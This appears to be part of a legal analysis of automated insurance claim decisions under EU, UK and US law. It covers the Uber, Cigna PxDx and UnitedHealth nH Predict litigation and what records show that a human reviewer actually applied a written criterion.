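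An insurer's fraud unit works much like Uber's team. Software flags a claim as suspicious, the insurer stops paying, and an investigator is supposed to find out whether the customer did anything wrong. A written procedure showing that investigators look at every alert would probably not have satisfied the Amsterdam judges. The insurer would do better with a list of closed cases in which an investigator called the customer, heard an explanation and paid the claim. The judgments concern drivers and do not bind courts in other countries, but they apply the same article that protects policyholders.

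The cost of losing such a case has since risen. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated deactivations. The French regulator CNIL, which worked with the Dutch authority, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human review, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations.

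The reasoning about the temporary suspensions could also make an insurer's fraud hold an automated decision of its own. A policyholder whose disability payments stop loses income while waiting, as does a driver who cannot work. Many insurers instead treat the hold as a step before the decision, which a person will make later.

### Germany's exception for insurers

Germany has used its power to authorise automated decisions by making a rule for insurance claims. Under section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act, software alone may decide a request under an insurance contract if the insurer grants it in full. Software may also reduce or refuse a request if the decision applies binding rules on what providers can charge for treatment, such as the official scale of doctors' fees. If the request is reduced or refused, the insurer must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision,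 and must tell the customer about these rights by the time it notifies them of the decision. Insurers may use health data for both kinds of decision, with safeguards.

If a doctor bills €300 for a service and the fee scale allows €220, the software can cut the bill. Section 37 does not let it refuse the whole €300 as medically unnecessary, because fee scales do not determine medical necessity. For that refusal, the insurer needs meaningful human review or another exception under Article 22. Section 37 also does not cover refusing an applicant, because she has no contract yet.

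This is similar to the line that most American states draw between approvals and denials. Under the German exception, the insurer has to show for a fee reduction that the software applied the scale correctly and that the letter told the customer how to reach a person, but not that anyone read the file beforehand.

### The EU AI Act and EIOPA's opinion

The EU's AI Act regulates the software as well as the decision. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The high-risk list does not include motor and home insurance or private insurers' systems for handling claims. So the Act would cover the model that priced the 45-year-old woman's life policy, but usually not the one that later flagged her family's claim.

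The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Insurers that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 also gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to ask for an explanation of the AI system's role, even if a human made the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR does not include this right.

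High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and insurers must keep any logs under their control for at least six months. The Act requires certain biometric identification systems to record who verified the results, but it has no equivalent requirement for insurance. A compliant log could therefore show when the model ran and what it produced, but not whether an underwriter read the output. Six months is also short for life insurance, where a dispute may start years after the insurer set the price.

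The oversight and logging duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July postponed them for this group of systems to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported. Until then, an insurer's duty to prove human involvement in the EU comes mainly from the GDPR.

An August 2025 opinion from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk, such as those for motor pricing and claims. It calls for human oversight, record-keeping and explanations in proportion to the risk. It creates no new legal duties and does not require a person to make each decision. An insurer could follow the opinion by monitoring a motor claims model as a whole and still breach Article 22 if the model refused a claim without human involvement.

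### The United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

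The British definition is close to the one in the EU guidelines, but Britain no longer bans most automated decisions. A motor insurer can let software refuse a claim if it tells the customer, lets her comment on and contest the refusal, and gives her access to a person who can review it. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use health data, which matter most to life and health insurers. For other decisions, a British insurer that doubts the quality of its human review can treat the decision as automated and provide these safeguards, so it has less reason than a French or Dutch insurer to claim that a person decided.

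The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, sets out the new definition in *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. A companion page, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention, which insurers may confuse. Human involvement happens while the insurer is making the decision and determines whether the decision is automated. Human intervention is a review that the customer requests after an automated decision. If an insurer's only detailed notes come from the appeal, they show that it provided a safeguard, but not that a person made the original decision.

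### Who has to prove what

American and European disputes start from different questions, so the same missing evidence can decide one case and barely matter in the other.

| Dispute | What the customer usually has to show | What the insurer usually has to show |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The decision affected her seriously, and there is reason to think software made it | A competent reviewer considered the data, or an exception applies |
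| UK Articles 22A to 22D | The same | Meaningful human involvement, or that it provided the safeguards and met any health-data conditions |
| US suit on a policy | The policy covers the loss | An exclusion applies, if the insurer relies on one |
| US suit under ERISA, where the plan gives the insurer discretion | The denial was unreasonable | Reasons and evidence in the plan's file that support the denial |

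The European position follows from the GDPR's principle of accountability. The CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case that a company that processes personal data must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness. The company also has the evidence. In the Uber drivers' case, the drivers could not have known what happened in Kraków, so Uber had to prove it.

In an ordinary American suit over a policy or a benefit, nobody has to prove that a person made the decision unless a statute, a regulation or the policy itself requires it. Evidence about the reviewer still matters because it can make a denial look reasonable or careless. A policyholder who alleges bad faith generally has to prove that the insurer acted unreasonably, and may need the insurer's documents to do so.

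The remedies differ too. A customer who wins under Article 22 may get an explanation, compensation or a new decision by a person, who may refuse the claim again. An American who wins a suit on the policy normally gets the claim paid, even if a doctor spent an hour on the file. The man with the broken hip could have a strong Article 22 case if he lived in Amsterdam and his insurer could not show that anyone had read the therapist's notes. In an American court, he would normally still have to show that he needed the care on day 17.

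## How have courts answered insurers who say a doctor decided?

The leading American rulings on this argument came in February and March 2025, in lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna. In both, the judge let customers go ahead with part of their case because the insurer had promised in its plan documents that clinicians would make the decisions. Both rulings were on motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes the customers' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. No court in these two cases, or in similar ones against Cigna and Humana, is known to have found, based on evidence, that a doctor's review was inadequate.

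### How Cigna's PxDx works

Cigna uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") on large numbers of bills for cheap tests and treatments. PxDx compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on each bill with Cigna's coverage policy, which sets out when each service is medically necessary. Claims that match go through quickly, and the rest go to a medical director for sign-off, according to Cigna's account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions.

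Suppose a policy covers a blood test for patients with bone disease, and a clinic bills for the test with the code for tiredness. PxDx would put the claim on a medical director's list, even if the patient has bone disease that the clinic left off the bill.

In the ProPublica article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) drew on internal documents and former executives to describe how Cigna's doctors denied claims. A former Cigna doctor told them, "We literally click and submit." Four months later, members sued in a federal court in California. In their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening patient files, and that the doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The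 plaintiffs took those figures from the ProPublica article, which cited Cigna documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

If the figures are right, Cigna's doctors spent a total of about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. But 1.2 seconds is an average, so it doesn't show what a doctor did with any one claim. A medical director who looked at a list of 50 denials for a minute and approved them all would average 1.2 seconds per claim. A minute is enough time to glance at every line, but not to read 50 medical records.

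### "A medical director pushes the button"

Six members of employer plans sued Cigna in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss, with different results for their three claims (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

| Claim | What the plaintiffs wanted | Result |
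|---|---|---|
| Denied benefits, under ERISA | Payment of the bills | Failed for all six |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, under ERISA | Mainly an order to change how Cigna handles claims | Survived for Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An order to stop the practice, and money back | Survived for Dababneh and Abbas |

The fiduciary claim most directly tests the argument that a doctor decided. ERISA requires a company that decides claims for an employer plan to follow the plan's terms. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna's policies promised that "a Medical Director" would make medical necessity decisions, and that PxDx made them instead. Cigna replied that the plaintiffs had defeated their own case by also alleging that doctors used PxDx to deny the claims, which Cigna argued meant that a medical director had made each decision.

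Drozd assumed, without deciding, that Cigna was entitled to the deference judges often give to a plan administrator's decisions. He still rejected Cigna's reading of the plan, under which an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language and was an abuse of discretion.

The ruling is strong in one respect, because Cigna lost even under the standard most favourable to it. But it depends on the allegation that PxDx made the decisions. If the evidence shows that medical directors considered each claim, the ruling will not help the plaintiffs much. Drozd also did not say how much more than pushing a button a medical director must do, including how long she must spend or whether she must open the patient's file. A medical director who compares the two codes with the coverage policy has done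 more than push a button, but she hasn't looked at the patient's history.

Drozd also had to decide whether the plaintiffs could get any remedy if they won this claim. He relied on *Hill v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan*, in which a federal appeals court reasoned that paying one patient's claim would leave an improper method in place for everyone else. A judge can instead order the insurer to change its method. A member can therefore challenge how Cigna decides claims without proving that it should have paid hers.

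### Why the claims for unpaid benefits failed

To recover a denied benefit under ERISA, a member has to identify the plan terms that entitle her to it. Cigna denied Suzanne Kisting-Leung's claim for an ultrasound. She quoted Cigna's coverage policy, under which the scan is medically necessary for suspected pelvic disease. Drozd held that this was not enough because the coverage policy is a set of guidelines Cigna uses to decide claims and does not necessarily match the plan. The other plaintiffs disputed Cigna's reasons for denying their claims but did not quote plan terms that covered the services. A general promise to pay for "covered health services" was too vague.

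This result is awkward for members because Cigna can use a coverage policy to deny a claim, but a member who meets the same policy still has to find support in the plan itself. A plaintiff therefore has reason to quote both the policy and the plan.

The plaintiffs may also have missed an easier route. In a footnote, Drozd mentioned reprocessing, in which the insurer has to decide a claim again. A member can ask for it by showing that the insurer applied the wrong standard and that she might be entitled to the benefit under the right one, without proving that she would win. The plaintiffs had not asked for reprocessing, so Drozd did not consider whether they qualified. He let them amend their complaint, but they went ahead with the claims that had survived.

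### The claim under California law

California's Unfair Competition Law lets people sue over a business practice that breaks another law. The plaintiffs relied on section 1367.01(e), the state's rule that only a competent licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna again argued that its medical directors were doctors and that they approved or denied the claims. Drozd replied that, if the allegations were true, PxDx denied the requests, and doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each could not have overseen PxDx.

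The 1.2-second figure therefore matters more to the state claim than to the fiduciary claim. In his reasoning on the fiduciary claim, Drozd relied on the plan's wording and the allegation that an algorithm decided, and did not mention the time. Even if Cigna showed that its doctors spent 20 seconds on each claim, it would still have to explain how a director who approves a batch has "made" each decision.

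Cigna's other defence was that ERISA displaced the state claim. ERISA exempts state insurance laws that are aimed at insurers and substantially affect how insurer and customer share risk. Drozd found that section 1367.01(e) did both. Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy under which someone or something other than a licensed professional decides medical necessity. He added that professional review makes the insurer more likely to pay.

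There are two reasons to be cautious about this part of the ruling. Cigna did not argue a separate form of preemption, which bars state claims that duplicate or add to ERISA's own remedies, so Drozd did not decide whether it applied. He also did not address whether the employers funded the plans themselves, which matters because the exception would probably not apply to a self-funded plan. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) describes the three remaining plaintiffs' plans as sponsored by their employers and administered by Cigna.

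### The letters that defeated three plaintiffs

Cigna won part of the case with evidence. It argued that Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs, Cristina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow, had no right to sue over PxDx because Cigna had not used it on their claims. Julie Kessel, a doctor and medical officer at Cigna, said in a sworn statement that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the healthcare provider, listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy applied. She found no such letters for the three women and concluded that PxDx had not reviewed their claims.

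The plaintiffs objected that Kessel had used hedging words such as "typically" when she discussed the remark codes on the denials. Drozd answered that her statement about the letters contained no hedge. The plaintiffs had alleged that Cigna routinely hid its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. Whether Cigna had used PxDx was also part of the fiduciary claim, so Drozd applied the stricter standard for deciding a case before trial. He found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not reviewed the three insurance claims, and the women lost their fiduciary and state-law claims.

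The letters persuaded him because Cigna said that its system produced one every time it used PxDx, so a missing letter was evidence that Cigna had not used the tool. A statement that Cigna normally tells patients about PxDx would have been weaker, because it would have allowed for exceptions.

Still, the inference depends on PxDx having sent every letter it should have. Any patients it missed would have looked exactly like patients whose claims it never processed. Nobody had tested this when Drozd ruled, since the parties had not yet exchanged documents. A better test would be to sample denials from the PxDx sign-off records and check that each one has a letter. The letters also showed only whether Cigna had used PxDx, not what a doctor had done with a claim.

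A record of this kind can also count against the insurer. Cigna admitted in its answer that it had used PxDx on some of Randall Rentsch's drug tests in 2016 and on some services that Abdulhussein Abbas received in 2023. It denied using PxDx on a CT scan for Abbas and did not admit using it on any claim by Samantha Dababneh.

Rentsch's case shows how a denial letter can affect the time limit for suing. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna had sent him a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. Based partly on this allegation, Drozd held that Rentsch had brought his state-law claim too late, because he could have discovered the practice long before he sued. The fiduciary claim survived because its time limit depends on what he actually knew, and he said he learned about PxDx from the ProPublica article in 2023. A month after the ruling, Cigna denied having sent the letter.

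### Cigna's defence on the merits

Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment and identifies claims whose codes do not meet its coverage policies. According to its part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed that the service was unnecessary. Cigna says they could do this efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical research. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give its own, and it denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

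This defence has some merit. If a policy clearly excludes a cheap test for the diagnosis on the bill, a careful doctor may need only a few seconds to agree that it isn't covered. Reading the whole medical record might add cost without changing the result. Cigna points out that even the ProPublica article described PxDx as a cheap way to identify claims that it "had a right to deny".

But the codes are only what the clinic put on the bill, and whether a treatment is necessary depends on the patient. Cigna also says its medical directors can and would overturn a denial on appeal if they receive information showing that the service was necessary. Cigna offers this as evidence that the process is fair, but it also suggests that directors sometimes lacked the information they needed to decide medical necessity when they first denied a claim. Whether that matters legally depends on whether a decision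 "by a Medical Director" means a decision about the patient or only about the codes.

The plan's wording concerns who decides, and section 1367.01(e) limits who may deny care regardless of the tools they use, so it matters little in this case whether PxDx is an "algorithm".

### Lokken: the forecast and the promise

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth include the estates of Medicare Advantage members whose plans stopped paying for their care. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's forecasts of how long patients would need care in place of a doctor's judgment about each patient. Georgetown Law's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* lists their claims, which include breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith.

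Their most specific allegation is that UnitedHealth set its staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast. For a patient with a forecast of 16 days, 1% is less than four hours. If the target applied to every patient, the forecast would in effect have become the criterion, and a reviewer could not have followed both the target and Medicare's rule when a patient recovered slowly. If it applied to the average across a caseload, staff could let one patient stay longer than forecast only if others left earlier. Either version would give staff a reason other than the patient's condition to end care.

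UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Medicare's regulator allows plans to use forecasts in this way, so the dispute is mainly about what UnitedHealth's staff did. If the tool was only a guide, the dates when the plan ended care should vary widely around the forecast, because patients recover at different speeds. Many decisions to end care on the predicted day would support the plaintiffs, though they would not prove that a reviewer was wrong about any particular patient.

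In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the two contract claims continue. Because federal Medicare Advantage rules take precedence, a state-law claim would have failed if it required the court to decide whether Medicare covered the care. The contract claims were narrower. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that its clinical services staff and physicians made coverage decisions. Tunheim could compare that promise with what UnitedHealth allegedly did without creating a new standard for Medicare plans or deciding what Medicare covers.

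UnitedHealth also argued that the plaintiffs should have finished Medicare's appeals process before suing. Courts can excuse patients from that requirement when further appeals would be futile or would cause irreparable harm, and the plaintiffs alleged both. Patients in a nursing facility need care immediately, and the plaintiffs said that a patient who won an appeal could soon receive another denial and have to start again. Tunheim excused them, but he did not find that the appeals were in fact futile, because he was still working from the plaintiffs' account. The complaint's figure that 90% of appealed denials were reversed is also an allegation.

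In *Barrows v. Humana*, filed in a Kentucky federal court in December 2023, members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans make a similar allegation about the same tool. They allege that Humana relied on its forecast to end rehabilitation that their doctors thought they needed. Humana has said it keeps a person in the loop whenever it uses AI in these decisions. The *Lokken* ruling does not bind the Kentucky court, and Humana may have described its decisions to members differently than UnitedHealth did.

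### When a promise creates the duty

Cigna and UnitedHealth had described their decision-making to customers, and the judges were willing to hold them to it without relying on a general rule that a person must decide insurance claims. The same argument could work against a home or motor insurer that promises a decision by a licensed adjuster, even though few statutes require one.

The exact wording of an insurer's promise matters. Cigna promised a decision by a medical director. UnitedHealth referred to clinical services staff as well as physicians, so it may be able to argue that a nurse's decision was enough for some patients. An insurer that promised only that a doctor would "oversee" its claims process would be harder to sue, because a doctor could arguably do that by setting the rules and checking samples, without seeing most claims.

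One objection is that this approach punishes insurers who describe a careful process and rewards those who say nothing. Insurers could also rewrite their documents. For a self-funded employer plan, that could remove the main basis of the fiduciary claim, because ERISA's rules do not require a clinician for the first denial. California insurers and Medicare Advantage plans would still need a health professional for medical necessity denials.

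The objection is weaker for decisions an insurer has already made. Customers and employers may have chosen a plan partly because a doctor would decide, and the insurer should not be able to charge for that and then treat it as a formality. Because insurers could rewrite their plans, regulators also have a reason to put the requirement in law, where insurers cannot change it.

### Where the cases stand

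The parties in *Kisting-Leung* now have much more evidence than Drozd had in 2025. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the plaintiffs' lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. Cigna agreed to make its last corporate representative available for questioning on October 13–15, 2026. That testimony will also be used in *Snyder v. Cigna*, a Connecticut federal lawsuit over PxDx that also relies on ERISA and state unfair competition law. The parties in *Snyder* have been exchanging evidence since March 2024, and the October testimony is the latest known step in that case.

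The latest known step in *Lokken* is a March 2026 order on what UnitedHealth must disclose. Georgetown Law lists *Barrows* (No. 3:23-cv-00654) among the cases it tracks, which include lawsuits filed as recently as this year.

Only two of the six original plaintiffs remain in *Kisting-Leung*. Abbas dropped his claims on August 12, 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Rentsch had already lost his state-law claim, so Dababneh is now the only named plaintiff with a claim under California law. Cigna has not admitted using PxDx on any of her insurance claims. If she is in the same position as the three women without letters, the California-law part of the case could fail.

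The next major question is whether the remaining plaintiffs can represent other members. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that Cigna members asked a California federal court on October 30 to approve a class of 3 million people. The court and date fit *Kisting-Leung*, whose plaintiffs had planned to file by October 29.

The plaintiffs argue that Cigna applied one process to everyone, so a single trial can decide whether it was lawful. Cigna answers that each service has its own coverage policy, that only some members appealed, and that patients who saw doctors in its network usually should not have owed anything. These differences would matter a great deal if the court had to decide which of 3 million bills Cigna should have paid, but they matter less to whether a doctor's approval of a batch counts as a decision by a medical director. Losing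 the benefit claims may therefore have made the case easier to bring as a class action, although the members could win a change in Cigna's process without gaining a right to have their bills paid.

The parties have asked the court to give Cigna until January 11, 2027 to respond and the plaintiffs until March 15 to reply. Drozd had set the trial for November 30, 2027, and the parties did not ask him to move it.

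## What record shows that a reviewer applied a written criterion?

If *Kisting-Leung* goes to trial, Cigna will need evidence of what its medical directors did with the claims. An insurer that says a qualified person decided under a written criterion is making six separate assertions, and it can lose if it fails to prove any one of them: that it used the right criterion, in the version then in force; that the reviewer had the qualifications and authority to decide; that she opened the evidence; that she made a finding on each element of the criterion; that her reason fits the facts; and that she was free to disagree with the software.

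Three federal appeal rulings from 2026 show why most of them matter. All three are about health benefits in employer plans under ERISA, and none involves AI. The plans gave discretion to the company deciding claims, so the judges asked only whether its decision was reasonable. They had the companies' files, whereas Drozd ruled mostly on allegations.

### The right criterion, in the right version

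Marc Roggenkamp asked Morgan Stanley's medical plan to approve an operation to replace two spinal discs with artificial ones. Cigna, which administers the plan, refused. In each of its letters, Cigna wrote that there were "not enough studies" to show that the operation works, and cited only its own Medical Coverage Policy No. 0104, which treats the operation as experimental for every patient. The plan instead defined a treatment as experimental if it was still undergoing clinical evaluation or had not yet received regulatory approval, and this definition prevailed if it conflicted with Cigna's policy.

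In *Marc Roggenkamp v. Morgan Stanley Medical Plan* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Cigna had abused its discretion. The trial judge had upheld the denial by reading the plan's definition himself and finding that the operation could reasonably fall within it. The appeals court ruled that this reasoning came too late because Cigna had never relied on the definition, and ordered Cigna to decide again using the plan's wording.

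Even with a perfect log of a spine surgeon spending an hour on Roggenkamp's file, Cigna would still have lost if the surgeon had applied only policy 0104. In *Kisting-Leung*, Drozd would not let a member claim benefits by quoting Cigna's coverage policy instead of the plan. In Roggenkamp's case, Cigna could not defend a denial that way either. The Roggenkamp ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind other judges.

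Insurers may still use guidelines to interpret a plan. In the Ninth Circuit's *R. R. v. California Physicians' Service* (2026), Blue Shield of California used a commercial guideline, MCG, to decide what "medically necessary" meant, and the judges approved because the guideline is nationally recognised and widely used. The record therefore needs the plan's wording, the guideline as it stood when the reviewer applied it, and the connection between them. If an insurer revises a guideline on July 1, a June 28 record that links only to "the current guideline" will then lead to the wrong version.

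### The reviewer and the file

Anthem paid for 21 days of a 13-year-old boy's stay in a residential mental health centre and then stopped. The father of the boy, C.E., appealed twice within Anthem and then sued. In *T. E. v. Anthem Blue Cross Blue Shield*, Hermandorfer (2026), writing for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that the denial was arbitrary, even though Anthem could name three doctors who had reviewed the case.

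The doctor who made the first denial apparently did not have the boy's medical records and had not spoken to anyone at the centre. He worked from a case manager's notes, and his one-page report described the boy as female. The doctor on the first appeal recorded that she had reviewed 1,131 pages. The doctor on the second appeal recorded reviewing 662 pages but did not explain his conclusion. The page counts did little to help Anthem because the doctors' reports did not address the most important evidence.

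A reviewer's independence can also affect how sceptically a judge reads the rest of the file. Blue Shield both decided claims and paid them, which gave it a financial reason to deny them. But it had hired an outside physician for the appeal, and the family offered no evidence that she depended on Blue Shield for income or that the company had a history of biased decisions. The majority therefore gave the conflict of interest no weight.

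None of the three rulings tested whether a reviewer was free to reject a software recommendation. An insurer could show that its reviewers had this freedom with the permissions in its claims system, a rule that overriding the software needs no supervisor's approval, and pay terms that do not reward denials. A target that tied the length of stays to a forecast, like the one alleged against UnitedHealth, would be strong evidence that reviewers were not free to disagree.

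### A finding on each element

The number of findings a reviewer needs to make depends on how the criterion joins its elements. *T.E.* and *R.R.* both involved MCG's guideline for adolescents in residential treatment, which joins its elements differently at the start and end of a stay.

A teenager qualifies for admission if he meets any one of three conditions: he is a danger to himself, he is a danger to others, or he has a moderately severe disorder that seriously disrupts his daily life. To refuse admission, the insurer's reviewer must find that he meets none of the three. The guideline allows a stay to end only if four conditions are all met: the patient's risk is acceptable, his daily functioning is acceptable, he has met his treatment goals, and a lower level of care can manage his needs. A reviewer who leaves one out has not shown that the stay should end.

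Anthem's two appeal letters gave one reason, that the boy was no longer at risk of serious harm. That reason relates to only one of the four conditions. It also had little to do with why he was there. Anthem's case manager had approved the stay for a mood disorder and problems with planning and self-control, and had noted that he denied any suicidal or homicidal thoughts. Hermandorfer called the explanation a non sequitur.

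Judge Richard Paez made a similar criticism in his dissent in *R.R.* He thought his two colleagues had focused on whether the teenager was dangerous, although serious disruption to daily life was enough for admission. The majority replied that almost all of the treatment centre's own notes showed that the teenager had not met the guideline at any point in his stay.

Many insurance rules instead require every condition to hold before the insurer pays. A home insurer that covers "sudden and accidental" water damage can therefore deny a claim on one well-supported finding, for example that the pipe had leaked for months. The record of that denial can be much shorter and still be complete.

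### Reasons that fit the facts

One of Anthem's doctors wrote that the boy "does well" on walks alone with staff. The note she cited only suggested that he "would probably do well" on such walks and that they might work in the long run. It described him as struggling with the programme, his peers and the staff. Anyone who compared her report with the note could see the mistake, which is a good reason to make reviewers cite the page.

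Anthem also never explained why it rejected the opinions of the boy's treating clinicians, or what had changed since it approved the first 21 days. The Sixth Circuit requires reasons for both. The Ninth Circuit was more lenient in *R.R.*, where four treating clinicians had written letters supporting the stay. Blue Shield did not respond to those letters in its own, and the majority held that ERISA did not require it to. Blue Shield also told the family that a partial hospitalisation programme would be enough, without mentioning that the teenager had already tried one, which discharged him on his third day.

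Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a blog by lawyers who represent insurers, describes a possible split between appeals courts. It reports that the Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits expect an administrator to respond to a treating clinician's opinion. The split does not fully explain the two results, because the treatment centre's notes mostly supported Blue Shield's decision and mostly contradicted Anthem's. But an insurer that responds to the treating clinician should have an adequate file in either court.

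Insurers still win many of these cases. The family in *R.R.* lost about $225,000 (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Shield Mental Health Claim Denial Upheld by Ninth Circuit*, 2026). In February, the Second Circuit upheld a plan's decision to stop covering residential treatment under written level-of-care guidelines (Law360, *2nd Circuit Upholds Ruling For Health Plan In Suit Over Residential Treatment*, 2026). But after *T.E.*, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned health plans that the Sixth Circuit may no longer be so favourable to them when members complain of thinly explained denials (*Sixth Circuit Implies New Requirements for Denial-of-Coverage Communications*).

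### Reasons given after the event

An insurer usually cannot defend an ERISA denial with a reason it thought of later, because a member can only answer reasons she has been given. Paez (2022), by the judge who dissented in *R.R.*, is a leading Ninth Circuit opinion on this rule. Lincoln Life had refused Vicki Collier long-term disability benefits. The trial judge upheld the refusal on the grounds that Collier was not credible and had no objective evidence, according to Justia's *Vicki Collier v. Lincoln Life Assurance Company* (2022). The appeal judges reversed because Lincoln had not relied on either reason when handling her claim.

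The rule did not stop Blue Shield from pointing in court to evidence that its letters had not cited. The Ninth Circuit allowed this because the evidence was already in the file, both sides had it, and it supported the same ground, that the stay was not medically necessary. Blue Shield could not have switched to a different provision of the plan. The family argued that the rule should hold an insurer to the facts in its letters, but the majority disagreed.

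That limit helps insurers with sparse records. Nearly any clinical argument fits under "not medically necessary", so a reviewer can write one vague line and leave the company's lawyers to search a thousand pages for support. Facts the lawyers find two years later may help uphold the denial, but they aren't evidence that the reviewer knew them.

A detailed internal record may not help either if the letter lacks detail. Anthem did not give the family its doctors' reports until the lawsuit. T.E. argued that the judges should therefore ignore them, as some other appeals courts would. Hermandorfer left the question open because Anthem lost even when the reports were considered. Until judges settle it, an insurer should put the reviewer's findings in the letter.

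### The ERISA claims regulation

Members of employer plans can see much of this material without waiting for a lawsuit. ERISA's claims regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Claims procedure*, requires every plan to have "administrative processes and safeguards" to ensure and verify that decisions follow the plan's documents and that, where appropriate, the plan treats similar claimants consistently.

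A member who appeals can ask for free copies of everything relevant to her claim. The regulation counts a document as relevant if it meets any one of four tests:

- the plan relied on it;
- someone submitted, considered or generated it in the course of the decision, even if nobody relied on it;
- it demonstrates that the plan followed its safeguards in making the decision;
- it is a statement of the plan's policy on the denied treatment for her diagnosis.

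The second test is broad enough to cover most software output. If a model produced a forecast while the plan was deciding the claim, the plan generated that forecast in the course of the decision, and it makes little difference if the reviewer says she ignored it. No ruling described here has applied the test to a model's output, but the wording gives insurers little basis for arguing that the test excludes it.

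The third test does not guarantee members proof that someone applied the criterion. The Department of Labor's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs* state that the department did not mean to prescribe a particular safeguard, and that a plan might use guidelines, fee schedules or periodic audits. The department expects a plan to disclose what it actually used for the claim in question, such as a checklist confirming that someone applied the rules correctly. It does not expect plans to create new documents for this purpose, and members cannot see other people's files. A plan that completes a checklist for every denial therefore has something useful to disclose, while a plan that audits a sample once a year may have nothing about this member.

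The Department of Labor allowed this flexibility because employers do not have to offer benefits. In the preamble to the rule, *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974; Rules and Regulations for Administration* (2000), the department described trying to reconcile members' protections with the voluntary nature of the system. But it wrote this long before software could recommend thousands of denials a day, when a missing checklist more often meant that a person had not filled one in.

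The regulation is stricter about disability benefits. A denial must explain why the plan disagreed with the professionals who treated the claimant. Before refusing an appeal, the plan must show the claimant any new evidence or reasons, and it may not hire, pay or promote reviewers according to how likely they are to support denials. A federal rule under the Affordable Care Act applies the requirements about new evidence and reviewers' pay to most employer health plans too.

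### An invented example: day 17

The regulation does not cover Medicare, so the man with the broken hip cannot use it. Suppose instead that a 58-year-old woman with an employer plan is recovering from hip surgery in a nursing facility, where she gets medical care and therapy. The regulation's special rules for health plans would not apply if the benefit covered only help with daily living. Software forecasts a 16-day stay, and the plan approves 16 days. On day 15, the facility asks for another week. Because the request is urgent and arrives more than 24 hours before the approval runs out, the plan has 24 hours to answer. A reviewer, Dr Lee, refuses the extension, and coverage stops on day 17.

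The plan pays for a facility only while the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and cannot safely get it elsewhere. The table compares two possible records of the decision. All the details are invented.

| Field | Weak record | Strong record |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Code M4, "not medically necessary" | Section 7.3 of the plan, 2026 edition, with the full text |
| Reviewer | Dr Lee | Dr Lee, rehabilitation physician, current licence, authority to extend or end coverage, no part in the first approval |
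| Time | Day 16, 10:31 | Request arrived day 15, 11:40. Dr Lee opened the file on day 16 at 9:58, saved a first view at 10:21 and decided at 10:31 |
| Software | Blank | Forecast of 16 days, model version 4.2, list of inputs. Dr Lee saw it at 10:22 |
| Evidence opened | Blank | Therapist's notes for days 12–15, nurses' notes, wound chart, surgeon's letter |
| Daily skilled care | Blank | No longer needed. The wound closed on day 14 (chart, page 3) and therapy is down to three sessions a week (therapist, page 11) |
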